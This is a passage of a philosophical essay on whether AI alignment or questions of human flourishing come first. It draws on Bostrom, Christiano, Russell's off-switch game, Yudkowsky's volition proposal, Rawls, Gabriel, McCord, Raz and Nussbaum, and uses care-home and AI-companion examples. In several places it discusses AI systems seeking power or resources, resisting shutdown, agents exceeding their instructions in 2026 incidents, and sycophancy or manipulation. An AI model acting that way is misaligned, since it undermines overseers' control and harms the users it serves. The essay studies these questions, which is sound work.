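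Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains such goals through what Aristotle calls hypothetical necessity, meaning what a thing requires if it is to serve its end. A saw, for example, must be made of something hard if it is to cut wood. People impose ends on AI systems by designing, training and deploying them, and a long task may then require resources or continued operation. Fourie allows that systems sometimes seek these by accident, but thinks developers should expect to manage this behaviour rather than eliminate it.

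*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. This objection concerns how likely a paperclip maximiser is, but Bostrom's thesis is only that one is possible. He also predicted that simple goals would be easier to build into a machine than human ones. That prediction looks weaker now that developers train language models on human writing, which is full of human values.

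*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the evidence that systems learn the wrong goals. In one well-known case, a game-playing program that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys it had no use for. Any current language model could explain why that is a mistake, and the paper finds no example that comes close to supporting predictions of catastrophe. But a system that can explain a mistake may still make it, if Bostrom is right that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents far more capable than that program exceeded their instructions, although none came close to disempowering humanity.

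The alignment-first view can rest on a more modest claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) suggests that nobody should be *extremely* confident, before releasing a very capable agent, that it won't seek power. That doubt is reason enough to check the agent first, even for people who don't expect it to seek power.

### What "aligned" means

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the researcher Paul Christiano defined an intent-aligned AI system as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". His stereotypical example of failure was a system that wants paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

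Alignment in this sense depends on what an assistant is trying to do. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its user likes them is aligned, though it has made a mistake. It would be misaligned if it knew the user wanted oranges and bought apples for purposes of its own. Whether the user ought to want oranges doesn't affect whether the assistant is aligned.

Other definitions are wider. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), a system is misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans". Suppose the manager of the care home wants to save staff hours and doesn't care about family visits. Assistant A, which saves 20 hours but reduces each resident's visits by three a week, could be perfectly aligned with the manager in Christiano's sense. In the wider sense it is misaligned if the residents are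 worse off, and nobody can judge that without some view of what their welfare is. So anyone who wants alignment to come before the question of ends must use something close to Christiano's definition, because applying the wider one already requires a view about ends.

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. Instead, a machine would aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from what people do. This uncertainty would give it a reason to let people turn it off, as Russell and his colleagues show with a model called the off-switch game.

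Suppose the care home's assistant is considering moving all visits to the weekend. It estimates a 70% chance that the plan is good, worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that it is bad, worth −15.

- If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
- If it asks the manager, who will block the plan only if it is bad, the expected value is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

So the assistant should ask. An assistant that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by asking, which is why Russell thinks fixed objectives are dangerous. The result also depends on the manager's judgement. If the manager misjudges 40% of good plans and 40% of bad ones, asking is worth 4.2 − 1.8 = 2.4, and going ahead without asking is slightly better. Russell's machine defers to people only as long as it estimates that they are good judges of what they want.

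### Why control comes first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on making superintelligence safe, gives the bluntest version of the argument in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). If nobody solves the technical problem of alignment, he writes, the designer's intentions will be "irrelevant to the outcome". A designer who had studied Aristotle for thirty years would do no better than one who had never heard of him. Yudkowsky calls arguments about what goals to give an AI "easy, fun, and distracting", and compares them to "planning the Victory Party After The Revolution" before there is any prospect of winning.

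The argument is strong partly because it seems to take no side about the good life. Hedonists, Aristotelians and the Pope disagree about what makes a life go well, but all of them want people to go on living. Strict utilitarianism is an exception. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that a strict utilitarian with enough power might take human bodies apart, because the atoms could produce more pleasure in another arrangement. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion, so the exception matters little in practice.

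People also agree about catastrophe much more readily than about flourishing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's ideas, gives the example that nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips, however long they thought about it, but might never agree on the best pizza toppings.

Carlsmith shows the limits of this agreement. He separates the fear that AI systems will kill people, steal from them and overthrow their governments from the fear that AI systems will steer the future by the wrong values. Law and ordinary morality have very strong rules against the first set of harms. To test the second fear by itself, he imagines kind, cooperative, law-abiding humans who spend all their spare money on paperclips and stack them neatly in boxes in their backyards. A neighbour may find this a sad way to live, but by the usual liberal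 standards it is none of the neighbour's business. So people could unite against an AI system that kills them without sharing a view about a peaceful future that contains very little except paperclips.

Another argument for this view is that time is short. In 2004 Yudkowsky worried that cheaper computing power would let careless researchers build something dangerous without understanding it. Bostrom thought that AI might go from human-level to superintelligent in days. Arbital advises developers who expect human-level AI within 20 years to aim for a system that carries out some limited task, and to leave humanity's deeper values to a later system. Philosophers have disagreed about flourishing for more than two thousand years, and it would be reckless to delay safety research until they agree.

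This is a very good argument against making engineers wait for philosophers, but a much weaker one for postponing the philosophy. The two kinds of work compete a little for money and public attention, but someone who studies how to keep a system from resisting shutdown would probably not otherwise be working out how much a family visit matters in a good life. Meanwhile, AI systems that are safe enough to sell already rank some human goods above others for the people who use them.

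### How to put the question off

Even Yudkowsky thinks that designers must give some thought to ends. He warns that a project could solve every technical problem and still fail at the last step by giving the system a bad task. His example is *With Folded Hands*, a science fiction story in which robots protect people from all pain and danger and take away their liberty.

Yudkowsky's solution is to have the machine work out what people would want if they were in a better position to judge. He begins with a man called Fred, who must choose between two boxes to get a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

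The coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of humankind applies the same idea to everyone and corrects for much more than missing facts. It is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It is called "coherent" because the system should act on these wishes where they agree. Where they conflict, as with the pizza, it should mostly leave people alone.

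Yudkowsky suggests ways to measure how far to trust such a prediction:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is.
- *Muddle* is how much it contradicts itself.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person as he or she is now.

Yudkowsky thinks a prediction needs much more support to justify pushing people towards something than to justify warning them off. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He was unsure, though, whether to build this caution in from the start.

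The best argument for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that it could correct its designers' own mistakes. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their values, to use Arbital's example, the world might now be organised around glorious deaths in battle. If they had told it to find out what they would want after learning more and hearing more arguments, they might have escaped their errors. Modern designers presumably have errors of their own that they can't see. This counts heavily against writing any complete theory of the good life into a powerful machine, including that of Aristotle, who defended slavery.

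Other philosophers would rather have people do the thinking themselves. The reference entry *long reflection* describes a proposal defended by Toby Ord, William MacAskill and others. Humanity would first reduce its risk of destroying itself to a low level. It would then spend a long time working out what is valuable, and only after that commit the universe's resources to any large, irreversible project. Suggested lengths for the reflection range from centuries to millions of years.

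Someone who shares Aristotle's view of virtue should prefer the long reflection to CEV. People acquire practical wisdom by making judgements, so a machine's prediction of what they would conclude might give them the right answer without making them wiser. But the long reflection needs a remarkably stable world. If superintelligent systems arrive in the next few decades, someone will have to give them goals long before the reflection is over. Whoever kept the peace for ten thousand years would also need great power, and would have to decide in the meantime which ways of life were too dangerous to allow.

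### Whether postponing is already a judgement

Yudkowsky concedes that it is. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision", he writes.

One judgement is whose wishes to count. Arbital proposes that the system extrapolate the wishes of everyone now alive, with equal weight, and leave out animals and the dead. The system would still protect animals if people's extrapolated wishes included protecting them. The reasons are partly political, since the dead can't withdraw their support from the project. A commenter on the page objects that someone rich might want votes weighted by present influence, and that a parent of many children might want future generations to count. None of these choices is obviously the natural one. The same problem arose in the care home, where the manager, a resident and her daughter valued a visit differently, and averaging their views required somebody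 to set the weights.

Arbital also considers what to do if 90% of humanity, even after ideal reflection, would be happy to own artificial minds as slaves and hurt them. It suggests letting the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project veto the result. This may be wise, but it means some conclusions are unacceptable however many people reach them. Leo XIV takes the same position about public debate, though he rules out different conclusions.

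Somebody also has to define what counts as an improvement. More knowledge looks fairly neutral, since Fred would thank anyone who told him about box B. "More the people we wished we were" is less neutral. A monk wishes he were humbler and a soldier wishes he were fiercer, and the process would apparently help each become what he wishes to be. Yudkowsky replies that if some moral argument is so clear that any open-minded person would accept it, the extrapolation will find it. Leo should find this reply attractive, since he believes that serious reasoning about human nature leads to values that apply to everyone. But it doesn't answer someone who thinks that what people would want, even after all their reflection, might still be bad for them.

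The designers of Russell's machine have likewise already decided that it should satisfy people's preferences, though the machine is uncertain what those preferences are. Tasioulas's objections apply to that decision.

People who postpone the question of what AI is for still rely on some judgements about ends: that human survival is good, that each living person's wishes matter, and that it is worth keeping options open. These judgements don't amount to a theory of the good life. Similarly, parents who refuse to choose a career for their daughter have made a judgement about what is good for her, but they haven't decided which career she should have. The ends-first view is right that postponing isn't neutral, but it would be wrong to conclude that we might as well settle on a full theory of the good life now.

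Postponing also works only for decisions that can wait. Humanity may be able to put off deciding what to do with other galaxies, but the care home has to buy an assistant this year.

### Where the two problems meet

Narrow alignment and the question of ends are separate problems, and a system can fail on either one.

| | Its makers' intention was good | Its makers' intention was bad |
|---|---|---|
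| **The system does what they intended** | A reminder system helps residents take the right medicines | A betting app finds the customers who are worst at stopping and sends them offers |
| **The system does something else** | A video service meant to help people find good films fills their evenings with clickbait | A dictator's system for finding dissidents keeps accusing loyal officials |

Research on narrow alignment moves systems from the bottom row to the top. This always helps in the left-hand column, but it can make things worse in the right-hand column, because the dictator's system would start to find the dissidents. Survival may be good on nearly every view of the good life, but control is good only if the right people have it. Bostrom himself warned in his early paper that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves.

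Defenders of the alignment-first view have a strong answer for the most powerful systems. If a superintelligence that escapes control would kill everyone, even a selfish owner who keeps control of it may be the lesser evil. Yudkowsky thought that well-meaning researchers were far more likely than terrorists to cause such a disaster first. But nobody expects a betting app to cause one, so a regulator can ask what the app is for before anyone knows how to control a superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about which problem comes first therefore depends on which systems people have in mind and how soon they expect the dangerous ones.

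Even the top left-hand cell is less secure than it looks, because the makers may be wrong about what is good. Bostrom, who invented the paperclip maximiser, also warned about ends. He feared a "false utopia", a future that people would now judge desirable but that had permanently lost "things essential to human flourishing".

It can also be hard to tell which kind of failure has occurred. If the care home's assistant ignores family visits, the designer may have forgotten them or may not have thought they mattered. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse what happens in either case. In their model, a person cares about several goods, and a robot with limited resources can trade one against another. Each good has a minimum level. The person gives the robot an objective that mentions only some of the goods.

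They prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, it leaves every unmentioned good at its floor. This is because, as long as any unmentioned good is above its floor, the robot can reduce it a little further and use the resources to increase a good that it counts.

Suppose the residents of a home need comfort, safety and company, and the value of their lives there is the sum of the natural logarithms of the amounts of each. Logarithms give diminishing returns, so the tenth unit of company is worth more than the fortieth. Each good has a floor of 1 unit. The home starts with 20 units of each, and then a new system gets 100 units to divide among them.

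| | Comfort | Safety | Company | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 20 | 20 | 8.99 |
| The system counts only comfort and safety | 49.5 | 49.5 | 1 | 7.80 |
| Equal shares | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 10.52 |

The system has 40 more units to spend than the home had at the start, but the residents end up worse off. It has done very well by its own measure, since comfort and safety have both more than doubled.

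The loss isn't inevitable. If the floor for company were 4 units instead of 1, the same neglect would give 48, 48 and 4, with a value of 9.13, slightly better than the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a loss is certain only if the floor of some omitted good is low enough, and if pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns help to meet the second condition. If value were the total number of units, neglecting company would not reduce it. The proof also assumes a robot that pursues one fixed objective to the limit, and in most homes someone would step in before company fell to 1.

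They propose two remedies, and both work in this example. The first is to stop the robot from changing anything that its objective leaves out. With company held at 20, the robot would divide the other 80 units equally between comfort and safety, for a value of 10.37. The second is for people to keep revising the objective as circumstances change. Combining the two does better still. Starting from 40 units of comfort, 40 of safety and 20 of company, a supervisor could hold safety fixed and tell the robot to balance comfort against company. That would give 30, 40 and 30, for a value of 10.49, and further rounds would bring the three closer to equal shares.

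The alignment-first view is right that the remedies work only if the supervisor can change the objective, the system doesn't resist, and the system doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. If a home can't correct its system, even a good understanding of companionship won't help.

But the supervisor also has to know that company belongs on the list, and the theorem doesn't establish that. If only comfort and safety were good for residents, the system would have raised the value from 5.99 to 7.80. The same result of 49.5, 49.5 and 1 would then count as a success, and a supervisor who believed that only comfort and safety were good for residents would have no reason to step in.

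## The view that people must choose their own ends

Even if the supervisor is right that residents need company as well as comfort and safety, a liberal would ask who gave the supervisor the authority to decide that for them.

The objection gets stronger as a system affects more people. A care home that promotes its own idea of a good old age affects perhaps forty people, some of whom could move. A company that builds one idea of the good life into a popular assistant may affect a billion people, including Catholics, Buddhists, hedonists and many who have never thought about the matter. Liberals conclude that neither a state nor a company should do this, even if the idea is correct. In political philosophy, "liberal neutrality" is the principle that public power should not rest on one contested idea of the good life. Leo XIV's call for open debate about AI's morality partly reflects the same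 worry.

### Why the disagreement is permanent

The best-known defence of this position is John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). As *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains, Rawls asked how there could be "a just and stable society of free and equal citizens" who disagree deeply about religion, philosophy and morality.

Rawls thought that such disagreement would never go away in a free country, and he called this the fact of *reasonable pluralism*. A state could end the disagreement only by force. Some people disagree because they are selfish or haven't thought, but careful and well-meaning people also reach different conclusions, because the evidence is complicated, they weigh the same considerations differently, and their lives have taught them different things. A hospice nurse and a mountaineer, for example, might argue for years about how much risk a good life should contain, and both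 could be reasonable.

A Catholic can accept reasonable pluralism and still think that Buddhists are wrong about the soul. The conclusion concerns what citizens may do to each other, not whether their views are equally true. Because citizens jointly hold the power to make and enforce laws, Rawls thought they owed each other reasons that people of other faiths could accept, at least on fundamental questions. He called this *public reason*. A Christian who wants shops to close on Sundays would have to talk about shop workers' need for rest, and not only about the Sabbath.

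Rawls hoped that people could still agree on principles of justice, each for their own reasons. He called this an *overlapping consensus*. A Baptist may support religious freedom because she believes God has no use for forced worship, and an atheist because he thinks no church has good enough evidence to justify compelling anyone. Rawls distinguished this from a truce. After Europe's wars of religion, many Catholics and Protestants tolerated each other only because neither side could win, and either might have resumed the fight once it was stronger. The Baptist and the atheist would go on supporting religious freedom even if one of them had all the power.

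### Gabriel's search for fair principles

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied these ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He asks whether an AI system should align with a user's literal instructions, her intentions, her preferences, her interests, or moral values. He doesn't think a system could rely on her interests alone, even if it knew what was good for her, because stealing might be in her interest and still be wrong. He prefers moral principles because a principle can combine the other targets. For example, a system might follow its user's wishes unless doing so would harm someone else.

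Somebody then has to choose the principles. One proposal is to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Gabriel doubts that any theory we can now name is the whole truth. Even if someone found the true theory, he argues, she could not convince everybody by evidence and reasoning alone. If she built it into a powerful technology anyway, she would be imposing it on everyone who still disagreed, which he warns could lead to domination. So he looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them.

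Human rights already have something like an overlapping consensus, with supporters in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid doing certain things to people. They rule out designing AI to help a torturer, but give designers very little guidance about what to build. Rights to education or health care would give more guidance, but fewer people agree on them. Gabriel also discusses a survey of 84 AI ethics documents, which found convergence on five principles, including transparency and privacy. The documents differed about what the principles meant, and companies had written the largest share of the documents.

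The veil of ignorance is Rawls's device for choosing principles fairly. People imagine choosing without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society, so none of them can choose rules that favor themselves. Gabriel thinks they would want AI to be safe. They would probably want people to keep some control over it, since each would know they had a life to lead. They might also insist that AI benefit the worst-off most.

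*Social choice* adds up people's actual views. The Marquis de Condorcet found a problem with this method in the eighteenth century. Suppose three residents vote on what the home's assistant should do when somebody seems lonely.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Call her family | Suggest an activity | Chat with her |
| Bill | Suggest an activity | Chat with her | Call her family |
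| Cora | Chat with her | Call her family | Suggest an activity |

Ann and Cora prefer calling the family to suggesting an activity. Ann and Bill prefer an activity to a chat. Bill and Cora prefer a chat to calling the family. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the home votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the order can determine the winner. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can avoid every problem of this kind while meeting a few mild conditions. Gabriel concludes that adding up views can't settle the deeper questions, such as whose views count. He treats a vote on principles after public discussion as a separate and more deliberate process.

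### Whether the argument applies to companies

Rawls wrote about states, which can put people in prison. He applied his principles of justice to what he called the *basic structure* of society, including its constitution, its economy and the family. A chess club can have eccentric rules because its members can leave. So a company might say that its assistant is more like a club than a state.

Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI has become part of society's basic structure, because algorithms help determine who gets bail, welfare payments, mortgages and job offers. A company's private goals can't justify using AI for these decisions. Its use needs a public rationale that people could accept despite their different beliefs. Gabriel also suggests that the basic liberties may now include protection from behavioural manipulation.

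He has since extended the argument to chatbots. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report he led, proposes that an assistant should respond to the needs of its user and of society, under principles that come from fair public deliberation. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) criticise a common industry standard, that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless. They think it is incomplete and the wrong kind of justification to offer people whose lives the system affects.

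This argument is convincing for welfare offices but less so for private assistants. If people could choose among fifty assistants, including one made by Carmelites and one made by hedonists, nobody could object to either on grounds of neutrality. The case for neutrality becomes much stronger if three companies supply nearly everyone, because leaving one company does little to free a person from the influence of the three. Breaking up the companies might then serve liberals better than making each assistant neutral.

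No one yet has the fair process that Gabriel wants. In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI (training a model on written principles) all fail to give a system's answers enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree about a moral question. A liberal who objects to Catholic or Aristotelian designers should therefore also object to much current practice.

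### McCord and the case for self-direction

Other liberals start from what choosing does for the person who chooses. Brendan McCord founded two AI start-ups and then the Cosmos Institute, which trains what it calls "philosopher-builders". In *3 steps to align AI with the ancient philosophy of human flourishing*, McCord argues that AI should take flourishing as its "North Star" and be guided by autonomy, reason and decentralisation. He rejects calls to pause AI because he expects a safety regime to stifle freedom, but he also disagrees with enthusiasts who treat technology as an end in itself.

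The Cosmos Institute's *In Defense of Self-Direction* describes autonomy as more than having options. It is a cultivated capacity to deliberate well about how to live, learn from experience and act on one's own judgement. Agency, by contrast, is the capacity to carry out choices. Someone with a superb assistant could have a great deal of agency and very little autonomy, because she gets whatever she wants while the assistant increasingly determines what she wants.

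McCord's main opponent is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Nudge*. In *Brave New World?* (2025), he argues that AI "choice engines" could help consumers overcome missing information and behavioural biases while preserving their autonomy. If a woman shopping for a car always underestimates what she will spend on petrol, the engine could put an efficient model at the top of her list. This is paternalistic, but she remains free to buy a sports car instead.

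In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, McCord grants that a buyer who follows an AI engine's advice may get a better car. His objection resembles Vallor's worry about moral deskilling, but he takes it from John Stuart Mill, who wrote that our mental and moral powers, like our muscles, improve only with use. After ten years of accepting the engine's advice on every important decision, the buyer may no longer have the judgement that would make opting out worthwhile. Deferring to the engine also becomes more sensible as the engine improves.

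McCord also asks who decides what counts as a bias. The engine is supposed to follow her informed preferences. Suppose she spends her savings on a year in Peru. The engine could treat this as poor self-control or as a reasonable love of travel, and her past choices may fit either description. If it treats the trip as poor self-control and she comes to agree, she will feel that she has become more rational. He calls this gradual transfer of priorities from the person to the system "constitutional drift".

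Sunstein fairly replies that nobody can exercise judgement about everything. Someone who lets a machine choose the car has more time to think about whether to marry. The Cosmos Institute's *AI vs. the Self-Directed Career* partly accepts this, since it recommends knowing when to use AI and when to step back. Its example is a physician who sometimes works through a diagnosis without the software's suggestions. There are also better designs than a ranked list. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, quoted in The New Republic, ended a critique of Sunstein with the wish "that I could be made a better chooser". A car-buying tool designed with that aim might show buyers what they spent on petrol last year and let them rank the cars themselves.

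The Cosmos Institute plainly doesn't think this position is neutral. *In Defense of Self-Direction* calls autonomy "the Central Human Good" and treats it as part of flourishing, so gains in welfare can't simply outweigh its loss. McCord therefore also holds an ends-first view, with self-direction near the top. A nun who has vowed obedience, or a man who is glad to let his parents choose his wife, could reasonably complain that an assistant built on McCord's principles was trying to change their values.

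Rawls saw the difficulty and tried to defend liberty without Mill's ideal of individuality, which he thought was one contested doctrine among others. On his view, the nun may give up as many choices as she likes, provided the law lets her leave the convent. An assistant that followed Rawls could help her obey her superior, while McCord's assistant might keep asking what she herself thought.

McCord could answer that autonomy differs from other ends because people need it to make any end their own. This argument has some force, since the nun's vow means more if she thought hard before taking it. But it shows only that autonomy matters at certain moments, and the nun may believe that the best use of hers was to give most of it up.

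### Neutral aims and unequal effects

Critics of neutrality often say that it is impossible. In *Nudging and Choice Architecture*, Sunstein argues that nobody can avoid arranging other people's choices. A New York Review of Books essay on his work describes a hypothetical café that serves soda in a medium cup unless the customer insists on a large one. A café that served large cups by default would be steering people too. An AI assistant has thousands of defaults like this, such as whether it ends its replies with a question that keeps the user talking.

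Rawls had already given up neutrality of *effect*. Equal treatment under the law may lead some religions to grow and others to die out, and no government could prevent that. He instead defended neutrality of *aim*, which forbids institutions to favour one way of life on purpose. The café passes this test if it serves medium cups because most people order them, but fails if it serves them because the owner thinks thin people live better.

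This answers the claim that neutrality is impossible, but it may make neutrality too easy. Suppose a company has its AI end every reply with a question because users like it, and learns that the questions keep thousands of lonely people talking until three in the morning. The company didn't aim at this, but now that it knows, keeping the default has become a decision.

A liberal can ask the company to change the default for a reason that nearly everyone could accept. Sleep is useful whether someone wants to pray, paint or make money. Rawls reasoned in the same way about *primary goods*, such as liberty, income and self-respect, which citizens need for almost any plan of life. But a list of primary goods is a partial judgement about what is good for people, chosen for being widely acceptable. So a careful liberal and a modest defender of the ends-first view disagree mainly about how far such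 judgements should go.

### Raz and the value of options

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that liberals should care about autonomy and should therefore give up neutrality. He thought an autonomous person needs adequate mental abilities, freedom from coercion and manipulation, and a decent range of options.

He explained the need for options with two examples. A man falls into a pit with enough food to survive, and for the rest of his life can choose only things like when to eat or scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal and must think constantly about escaping it. Both make choices all day, but his are all trivial and hers are all about survival, so neither can do much to shape their own life.

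Raz then argued that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good. A choice between two worthwhile careers makes a life richer, but the chance to become a successful blackmailer adds nothing to it. Good options also depend on other people, since nobody can play in an orchestra alone. He concluded that governments should support worthwhile ways of life and may discourage worthless ones. They should rarely use criminal law for this, because prison takes away a person's control over nearly everything. They can instead subsidise orchestras and tax casinos. A government that applied this view to AI would pay for systems that bring neighbours together, but not for ones that merely hold their attention.

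Liberals who favour neutrality reply that the subsidy is more coercive than it looks, because someone who loves darts and hates Brahms still has to pay the tax that funds it. Jonathan Quong, a follower of Rawls, adds that perfectionist subsidies are usually paternalistic, because they rest on the assumption that citizens wouldn't use the money well if they kept it. Raz's defenders can point out that the market isn't neutral either, since it favours whatever makes money.

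Quong's complaint seems right about a central authority that judges everyone's way of life. It is weaker when many towns, churches and charities each support what they value. For the same reason, Raz's view is easier to accept from the maker of one small app than from the maker of an assistant that everybody uses.

### Capabilities

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum offer an account of the good that tries to leave people free, based on what they are able to do and be. Sen compared a fasting person with a starving one. Neither eats, but the fasting person could eat and chooses not to. The starving person lacks a *capability*, a real opportunity to live in a certain way.

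Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, play and "affiliation", the ability to live with other people and care about them. She thinks a just society must bring everyone up to a minimum level of each, and then let adults decide which to use. Gabriel reports some agreement across cultures on measures based on capabilities, and he thinks disagreement about the core of well-being is fairly narrow.

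The care home has been scoring assistants by the number of family visits residents receive. Someone who followed Nussbaum would instead count the visits residents *could* have, which depend on whether the bus runs on Sundays, whether a daughter can find a free hour in the timetable, and whether the resident can hear her. The score would no longer fall when a resident sends her visitors away.

Liberals can object that a list of capabilities is still a theory of the good. A strict monk, for example, may wonder why he should pay for other people's ability to play. Nussbaum hopes her list can win an overlapping consensus, while Sen declines to fix a single list and leaves the choice of capabilities to public discussion.

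There is a more awkward problem if Mill was right that mental and moral powers, like muscles, need exercise. Someone who hasn't made small talk for ten years may lose the ability, much as he might lose his French. Protecting his capability for friendship would then require encouraging him to use it. That comes close to telling him how to live, which the approach was meant to avoid.

### A companion in place of people

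Martin is 58, healthy and divorced. He tells his AI companion that he has had enough of people. He wants it to be his only company from now on, and he wants it to stop suggesting that he ring his sister. What should the designers have it do?

They shouldn't assume the companion is bad for him. In an interview published by Google, Gabriel said that the evidence on companions is complicated and that using one can be really beneficial. He worries more about people forgetting what they are talking to. In *All Too Human?*, Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues also say the effects of human-like AI are often benign, but they warn that emotional ties can lead to over-reliance and so infringe on people's autonomy.

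An Aristotelian will say that Martin is wrong about his own good, since Aristotle thought that nobody would choose to live without friends, even if they had every other good. A Rawlsian needn't dispute this. Societies have always had hermits, and the law should leave Martin alone. But the company must not deceive him or make it hard for him to cancel.

The veil of ignorance gives a less obvious answer about reminders. Suppose 100 people make Martin's request. Some are true hermits who will never regret it. The others are going through a bad year and will each lose 10 points of well-being, by their own later judgement, if they drift away from everyone. A monthly question about whether they still want this irritates all 100 people, lowering each one's well-being by 1 point, but it brings a quarter of the second group back to their friends in time.

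If *R* people would come to regret the choice, the reminders cause a loss of 100 points and prevent a loss of 2.5*R*. A designer who maximises the average should include them only when *R* is more than 40. A designer who gives priority to the worst-off group would include them however many hermits there are, because they cut the average loss in that group from 10 points to 8.5. Letting people turn the reminders off would spare the hermits, though some of the others would turn them off too. The designer can't work out *R* from behind the veil. Even the decision to trust people's later judgement over their present one needs a defence, because in a year's time Martin may simply have got used to his sister again.

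McCord would look at how Martin came to make the request. If he reached it after months of thought, he may be directing himself. If the companion spent those months agreeing with every complaint he made about his friends, it helped produce the wish, and granting it would continue the drift. The designers could learn more by checking what the system had been telling Martin than by asking him whether he felt free.

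Raz's followers would probably refuse to sell a setting called "only company". They could let Martin spend every evening with the companion, since forcing him out of the house would be worse, but they wouldn't advertise this as just another lifestyle choice. Nussbaum's followers would want him to still be *able* to return to people. They might have the companion keep his sister's number and practise a difficult phone call with him if he ever asked.

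All of these designers could accept a companion that does most of what Martin wants, doesn't try to keep him using it, and asks now and then whether he has changed his mind. They still disagree about whether to offer one before anyone asks. That matters a lot commercially, because far more people will accept an offer on a lonely evening than would think to ask.

Martin may also ask the companion whether he is right to live like this. Agreeing with him would not be neutral. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a system that respects pluralism must keep real conflicts of values visible instead of repeating the user's opinion back to him. The companion could tell Martin that some hermits seem to have lived well, that most traditions put friendship near the centre of a good life, and that he could ring his sister every Sunday for a month before he decides.

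## The view that AI can be built to support flourishing

Martin's companion could pass every safety test its makers run and still leave him worse off. It might never lie to him or help him hurt himself, but keep him pleasant company while he loses touch with his sister. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) think most alignment research would miss a harm like this, because researchers have mainly tried to stop AI systems from doing bad things. The group, which includes employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in their own names, wants developers to build systems that stay safe and also actively support flourishing, a programme they call positive alignment.

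Laukkonen and colleagues compare this approach to a change in psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists concentrated on mental illness. They got better at diagnosing and treating it, but a test for depression can't show what a good life contains, since someone can have no symptoms and still find life pointless. Positive psychologists began to study purpose, virtue and well-being directly. Some of their methods also reduced psychiatric symptoms, and Laukkonen and colleagues hope that training AI systems towards good behaviour would likewise make them less prone to flatter or manipulate people. So far this hope rests on an analogy, and a language model may not respond to training as a patient responds to finding a purpose.

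They also picture an AI system's possible behaviour as a landscape. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and manipulation are two bad attractors. Safety rules are like hills that keep the marble out of those bowls. That leaves a wide plain of behaviour that is safe but not especially good for anyone, and Martin's companion is on it. Positive alignment would add good attractors. Nobody has measured such a landscape, so the picture illustrates the proposal but isn't evidence for it.

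Laukkonen and colleagues describe the present approach as a "floor without ceiling", because safety rules set a minimum but don't describe excellence. They also argue that these rules contain moral judgements that developers rarely acknowledge, so a model may refuse to help build a bomb but agree to help a factory farm run more efficiently. They add that nobody can list every harm in advance as AI systems act in more kinds of situation. They accept that people agree more easily about harms than about goods, and that a developer who can't get a system to follow instructions has little chance of getting it to support flourishing.

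Proponents of this view do not choose between accounts of flourishing as pleasure, satisfied desires, a list of goods or the exercise of human capacities. They suggest that these reinforce each other, since virtue helps people reach worthwhile goals, which satisfies them and makes them happy. This is often true, but designers need help with cases where a person gains one of these without the others, as when an assistant writes a daughter's letters to her mother.

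They answer that users and communities should decide. They think an AI system could advise people the way a lawyer advises a client, who hires her for her judgement but can still overrule her. Unlike Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, their proposal doesn't assume that everyone's wishes would converge. They imagine a market in which a parent could buy a homeschooling module from an educational charity and add it to a general-purpose model. This largely answers the charge of paternalism, but Martin would presumably buy the module that never mentions his sister. Guidance that people must ask for mostly reaches those who already want it, though sales of nicotine patches suggest there may be many of them.

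### From training data to evaluation

Laukkonen and colleagues have proposals for every stage of development. For an AI tutor that teaches algebra to a twelve-year-old, they would mean roughly this:

- *Data*: Developers add writing that shows patient teaching and honest friendship, from many cultures, as well as removing abuse. Where too little of it exists, they have models write more.
- *Pre-training*, in which a model learns from a huge body of text: Developers test early for truthfulness and moral reasoning, because later training sometimes fails to undo what a model learned at this stage.
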